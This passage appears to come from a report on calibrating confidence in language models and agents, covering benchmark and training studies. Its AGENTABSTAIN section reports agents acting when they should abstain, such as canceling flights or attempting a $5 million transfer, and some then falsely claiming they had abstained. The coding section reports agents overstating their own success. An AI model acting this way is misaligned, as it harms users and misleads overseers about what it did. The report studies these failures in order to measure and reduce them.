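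Switching to a stricter threshold after a drift alarm usually helped. On a stream of exam questions, it reduced the share of runs that exceeded the 10% target from 100% with a fixed threshold to 84% for the larger model, and from 98% to 44% for the small model. But on customer requests that often matched none of the listed intents, the small model's share rose from 20% to 38%, because it answered fewer requests and its remaining answers were no safer.

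With new labels, the system could answer again in some settings. After retraining the larger model, the researchers used 160 labeled examples to certify a separate threshold for each new task. The model had previously answered none of the customer requests, but it now answered 67% of them with an error rate of 3.5%. On financial news, it answered only 7.3% of inputs and got 27% of those wrong, even though the threshold had been certified.

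## Language-model agents: whether they know when they will fail

SHIFT-JEV's models choose from a fixed list of options, so every option has a probability. A language-model agent writes free text, calls tools and reads the results, often over dozens of steps. To decide whether to continue or ask for help, it needs the probability that the whole task will succeed. Developers can estimate a language model's confidence from its token probabilities, the agreement among its answers or the confidence it reports when asked. All three become less reliable or require more computation over a long task.

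### Three measures of confidence

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a developer can combine the probabilities of the tokens it chose to estimate its confidence in the whole text. Their product shrinks as the text gets longer, so developers often use the geometric mean instead. That average can hide uncertainty about a decisive choice. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 tokens and assigns a probability of 100% to all but one, which selects one of two bank accounts and has a probability of 50%. The geometric mean is $0.5^{1/1000}$, or 99.93%, even though there is a 50% chance that the agent picked the wrong account.

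The second measure is self-consistency, the rate at which independent answers to the same question agree. Comparing only final answers keeps differences in wording from counting as disagreement. But drawing ten samples at each of 50 steps takes 500 model calls instead of 50, and a model that gives the same wrong answer every time gets a perfect score.

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, reduce the number of samples. Let $S$ be the probability that a second answer would match the first, and let $B$ be 1 if one actual second answer matches and 0 if it doesn't. For any score $U$ computed from the question and first answer, such as its token probability,

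$$E[B \mid U] = E[S \mid U].$$

A single comparison between two answers gives little information about one question, so the method pools comparisons across many questions. If 200 questions have scores near 0.9 and the second answer matches the first on 140 of them, the method assigns a confidence of 70% to that score. The developer needs two answers per question to fit the correction, but no labels. Once the model is in use, one answer per question is enough. Across five tasks and nine models, the method substantially improved calibration. It depends on agreement tracking correctness, which unlabeled data cannot confirm.

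The third measure is stated confidence, which the developer gets by asking the model for a probability. This requires almost no extra computation, but no theory guarantees that the probability is accurate. Matsnev (2026) argues in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* that it is still often the only practical option. Most commercial services don't expose token probabilities or a model's internal activity, repeated sampling is slow, and training a separate predictor requires labeled records of past tasks.

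A single confidence number can also mix doubts that call for different responses. If a user asks a shopping agent for "a shirt" without giving a color or size, the agent should ask. If the request is clear but many products look similar, it should search more carefully. Matsnev therefore prompts the agent at every step for separate numbers for its confidence in the action and its doubt about whether the request is complete. The agent asks for clarification when that doubt passes a threshold.

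Matsnev tested this with five models on simulated household tasks, half of which lacked necessary details. The agent's F1 score was on average 73% higher than with a single confidence number, and 36% higher than with a method that also kept past confidence in the agent's memory. F1 combines the share of clarification requests that were needed with the share of incomplete tasks the agent caught. If far fewer than half of real requests were incomplete, a larger share of the agent's questions would be unnecessary.

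### Adding up uncertainty over a task

Most measures for language models cover one answer to one question. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, extend them to a whole trajectory, the sequence of an agent's actions and what it observes after each one. If $U$ is entropy, the total uncertainty over $T$ turns is

$$U(E_0, O_0) + \sum_{i=1}^{T}\bigl[\underbrace{U(A_i \mid E_{i-1}, O_{i-1})}_{\text{action}} + \underbrace{U(O_i \mid A_i, E_i)}_{\text{observation}}\bigr].$$

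Here $E_0$ is the task, $O_0$ is the user's first request, $A_i$ is the agent's action at turn $i$, and $O_i$ is the reply from the user or a tool. The state $E_i$ includes the conversation so far and the contents of any database. The first term covers uncertainty about the task and the request, which measures designed for single answers usually leave out.

Oh and colleagues want failed trajectories to have higher total uncertainty than successful ones on average. The sum doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a customer asks for a flight "on Friday" and is equally likely to mean either of two Fridays. Three agents handle the request differently:

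| Agent | Action uncertainty | Observation uncertainty | Chance of booking the right day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks a Friday at random | 1 bit | 0 | 50% |
| Always picks the earlier Friday | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Asks the customer, then books | 0 | 1 bit | 100% |

The agent that asks has as much total uncertainty as the one that guesses at random, and more than the one that always makes the same guess. A useful measure would have to distinguish uncertainty that the agent resolves from uncertainty that it ignores.

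The researchers then tried existing measures on $\tau^2$-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. They averaged each measure over the agent's own actions or tokens, leaving out the observations. AUROC here shows how well each measure separates failed tasks from successful ones, where 50% is chance.

| Model and tasks | Success rate | AUROC: token log-probability | AUROC: token entropy | AUROC: stated confidence |
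|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 50.9% | 59.7% | 58.0% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 51.7% | 62.4% | 61.1% | 68.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 44.7% | 46.9% | 46.8% | 52.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 96.5% | 64.5% | 66.4% | 58.0% |

Token probabilities had a statistically significant correlation with success only for GPT-4.1 on telecom tasks. Kimi-K2.5's AUROC on telecom tasks was similar, but it failed so few of them that the estimate is imprecise. On retail tasks, Kimi-K2.5's token probabilities predicted success no better than chance. Oh and colleagues did not test agreement among samples, which they consider to require too much computation for long tasks.

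### Predicting success on coding tasks

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared estimates of an agent's chance of success made before it started a task, while it was working, and after it had produced a patch. The study used 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems that require changing an average of 107 lines across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks, and a second agent running on the same model estimated the probability of success. The second agent could read the code but not run it.

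After the work, every model greatly overestimated its success:

| Model | Actual success | Predicted after the work | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 62% | 58% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 53% | 51% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 64% | 55% | 64% |

Seeing the finished patch did not help the agents separate successes from failures. For all three models, estimates made before the work had a slightly higher AUROC than those made after it, though no difference was statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one case, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success before starting because the fix required knowing an exact setting in the Chromium browser engine. After reading a tidy patch, the reviewing agent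 raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

The agents' estimates of success fell as they worked. Between the first and third quarters of the task, Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% to 17%, GPT's from 67% to 47% and Gemini's from 87% to 67%. By the third quarter, Claude was underconfident by 10 points. GPT's and Claude's estimates fell by similar amounts whether the task later succeeded or failed, so a drop gave little warning of failure. Only Gemini's estimates became better at separating successes from failures, with AUROC rising from 49% to 64%.

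The researchers then told the agent doing the final review to look for bugs before estimating the chance that the patch was correct. In one task, the standard reviewer approved a one-line addition with 85% confidence. The reviewer looking for bugs found that a later step in the program would discard the new field, and gave the patch a 25% chance of being correct. Across all the models, the share of failed patches that received at least 70% confidence fell from 72% to 45%. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 42% to 30% for GPT and from 37% to 24% for Claude. The cost per review rose from $0.23 to $0.52.

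Lower estimates improve calibration whenever a model is overconfident, even if they carry no new information. To check for this, Kaddour and colleagues compared how much the new prompt lowered estimates on successful and failed patches:

| Model | Average drop on successful patches | Average drop on failed patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
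| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

For GPT, the prompt to look for bugs lowered all estimates about equally, so recalibration could have the same effect. Applying Platt scaling to the standard reviews reduced GPT's ECE to 1%, compared with 30% under the bug-finding prompt. For Gemini and Claude, the prompt seems to have added information, because estimates fell further on failed patches than on successful ones. With only 100 tasks, however, neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.18 and 0.09).

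Even with an ECE of 1%, the recalibrated estimates may not have been useful. GPT's standard reviews had an AUROC of only 58%, so accurate calibration would move most of their estimates close to 35%, much as the forecaster gives every patient the same chance of disease. The correction would also become inaccurate when the success rate changed. In October 2026, Scale Labs, the research arm of Scale AI, listed three agents that solved at least 99% of tasks on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a later version of the benchmark. Applying GPT's old correction to agents like these would make them appear to fail most of their tasks.

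Averaging several models may not help either, because they share their overconfidence. Before starting work, the three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When they looked for bugs, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right about 38% of those.

### Knowing when not to act

An agent can avoid harm without an accurate probability if it recognizes when it should not proceed. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures this ability with a benchmark of 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in a pair share a simulated environment and differ in one detail. The agent should complete the first version, but in the second the changed detail gives it a reason to refuse or ask. For example, a user might want a briefing based on the approved 2024 draft of a policy, but in the second version the registry lists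 the approved draft as 2025.

An agent passes a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. An agent that always acts and one that always refuses therefore both score zero, and random choices cannot score above 25% on average. On tasks that change something, such as sending money, a program checks whether the agent took the critical action, and a language model judges whether its reply amounts to a refusal or a question. The agent must get both the action and the reply right on these tasks, while on tasks that only request information, the language model's judgment is the only check.

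Liu and colleagues tested 17 models in July 2026 or earlier:

- OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B
- Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7
- Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro
- MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, DeepSeek V3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro

On average, the models were right on 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should abstain. Their average score on pairs was 45.7%, close to the 47.6% expected if the two skills were unrelated. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest pair score, 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. Gemini was right on 90.5% of the tasks where it should act but only 65.4% of those where it should abstain, while Claude scored 76.5% and 79.0%. Claude was the only model that abstained more reliably than it acted.

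The reason for abstaining mattered more than when it became visible. Agents did best when they lacked a necessary tool, passing 67% of those pairs, and worst when pieces of evidence conflicted, passing 28%. In 74% of the failures where the warning appeared during the work, a tool had already returned it but the agent didn't use it.

Agents were also no more careful when their actions had consequences. They abstained correctly on 58.5% of tasks that would change something and 61.8% of tasks that only requested information, even though mistakes on the first kind of task do more harm.

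Liu and colleagues sorted the results of tasks where the agent should abstain into four kinds:

| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent withholds the action and explains or asks | 59.9% |
| It withholds the action but does not say why | 17.8% |
| It goes ahead without objecting | 19.7% |
| It takes the action and then claims to have abstained | 2.6% |

The last kind is the rarest and the most misleading. Seven models canceled a customer's flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In another task, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't contain enough money.

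Each model attempted each task once. A language model generated the tasks, though three human reviewers each judged at least 94% of a sample of 100 pairs to be well designed. Newer results come from HiL-Bench, which tests the narrower skill of noticing missing information and asking about it. In October 2026, Scale Labs listed scores of 79.7% for Muse Wonder 1.0, 66.9% for MuseSpark 1.3 and 65.3% for GPT-6 Astra. These scores are not comparable with scores on pairs, and HiL-Bench does not cover conflicting evidence, where the earlier agents did worst.

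### Calibration on very hard questions

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in subjects from mathematics to classics, gives a longer record of calibration. Each model answers a question and states its confidence from 0% to 100%. The organizers then compute a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error,

$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2},$$

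which gives large gaps more weight than the ECE does. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* reports errors above 80% at the benchmark's first publication, with accuracy below 10%. On the leaderboard in November 2026, the six most accurate entries with a calibration figure had errors of 20% to 51%.

Part of this decline would have happened even if the models had not become more cautious. A model that always states 95% confidence has an error of 92% if it is right 3% of the time, and 45% if it is right half the time. As a rough check, adding accuracy to the RMS error gives an upper limit on a model's average stated confidence, because the error is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) provide the figures for the first four models in the table below, in *A benchmark of expert-level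 academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The figures for the next four come from an encyclopedia article, *Humanity's Last Exam*, which copied them from the leaderboard in February 2026.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Average confidence at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% | 92% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50% | 75% |
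| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 91% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50% | 96% |
| Most accurate entry, November 2026 | 54.8% | 39% | 94% |
| Second most accurate entry, November 2026 | 46.5% | 20% | 67% |

The most accurate entry in November could have been as confident on average as GPT-4o, with its better calibration coming entirely from better answers. The second entry must have been much less confident. Progress has not been steady either. An entry on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* in August 2025 already had a calibration error of 34%, with 20.3% accuracy, so its average confidence was at most 54%.

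The organizers' choice of questions also inflates the calibration errors. They tried each question on several leading models and kept it only if the models failed or, for multiple-choice questions, did worse than guessing. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 80% confidence to each of 100 answers and gets 20 wrong. If the organizers keep only those 20 questions, the model's accuracy on them is zero and its calibration error is 80%. The errors at launch are therefore weak evidence of how those models were calibrated on ordinary questions, or even on unfiltered hard ones.

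Later models were not used in the filtering, so the effect on them should be weaker, but it may not disappear, because models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. Errors in the answer key also cause some confident, correct answers to be marked wrong. The encyclopedia article cites an investigation by FutureHouse, a research organization, which suggested that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. These subjects make up 18% of the exam, so that would affect roughly 5% of all questions, too few to explain an error of 39%.

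### How training rewards guessing

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning that uses automatic checks, giving 1 point for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. This encourages guessing, because a wrong answer scores the same as no answer. The reward also doesn't depend on the confidence the model states, so the training does nothing to keep that confidence accurate.

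Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, measured the result by training two models on mathematics problems. With a reward for correctness alone, the larger model's accuracy rose from 75.1% to 83.3%, but the AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 61% to 53% and its ECE rose from 13.7% to 16.2%. The ECE rose more on unfamiliar material, going from 24.8% to 40.0% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

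One remedy, which Damani and colleagues proposed in 2025 under the name RLCR, adds a Brier score to the reward. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is $c - (q - c)^2$. For an answer with probability $p$ of being correct, its expected value is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2.$$

This is highest when $q = p$, because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, and its value there is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right. The average is 0.25 for an answer with a 50% chance of being right and 0.81 for one with a 90% chance.

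Both parts of the reward are necessary. Without the point for correctness, the best expected reward would be $-p(1-p)$, which is zero whether an answer is certainly right or certainly wrong. A model could then earn the maximum by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence.

CALIBER has the model state its confidence twice, once before it starts reasoning and once after it answers. Finlay and colleagues train the first number to match the model's success rate over several attempts at the question, because the model has only the question to go on at that point. They train the second number to reflect whether that particular answer is correct. If a model solves a problem in six of eight attempts, the target for the first number is 75% on every attempt, while the target for the second is 100% on the six correct attempts and 0% on the other two. The method also keeps the reward for correct answers.

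### Whether the gains carry over

All this training used mathematics problems with numerical answers. Finlay and colleagues then tested the models on science questions (GPQA), general knowledge (TriviaQA) and obscure facts (SimpleQA). The table gives the ECE of the final stated confidence for models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters. The RLCR figures come from the researchers' own training runs.

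| Test | 7B: correctness only | 7B: RLCR | 7B: CALIBER | 30B: correctness only | 30B: RLCR | 30B: CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 21.1% | 9.2% | 2.8% | 16.2% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| GPQA | 60.9% | 14.9% | 9.3% | 40.0% | 13.0% | 2.5% |
| TriviaQA | 31.7% | 16.1% | 8.2% | 41.8% | 14.4% | 11.1% |
| SimpleQA | 78.9% | 54.6% | 29.6% | 94.2% | 43.7% | 39.9% |

Scoring stated confidence improved calibration on every test, including on subjects absent from training. Calibration error remained highest on SimpleQA, where both models were right only about 5% of the time. The larger CALIBER model still had an ECE of 39.9% there, slightly worse than the 37.4% of another method that scores confidence.

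Lower calibration error did not always make the probabilities informative. On GPQA, the smaller CALIBER model was right 38.2% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.246, worse than the 0.236 it would have scored by stating 38.2% for every answer. The larger model scored 0.205, better than the 0.244 it would have scored by always stating its own average accuracy. On SimpleQA, both models did much worse than such a constant forecast. A developer would need labels from the new domain to know which constant to use, though.

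Swapping the two training targets shows that matching each number to the information available matters most on unfamiliar subjects. On mathematics, the smaller model was slightly better calibrated with the targets swapped. On the other three tests, both model sizes had a lower ECE with the original targets. Finlay and colleagues suggest that the model learns to recognize a question's subject and difficulty by being trained to give the first number, but they have not tested that explanation directly, and they did not test tasks with tools.

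These tests change the subject but not the language, whereas Zollo and colleagues included mathematics problems in eight languages, including Arabic and Indonesian. Their example is a tutoring program that must decide whether to answer a child or call a teacher. They report that confidence estimates were more robust when they learned a new score from agreement among the model's answers, rather than only correcting token probabilities. The method needs no labels, so a developer can also refit it on questions in the new language. Its formal guarantee covers only how often the model would repeat its answer, so if the model knows a language poorly and makes the same mistakes each time, its confidence will be too high even when the guarantee holds.
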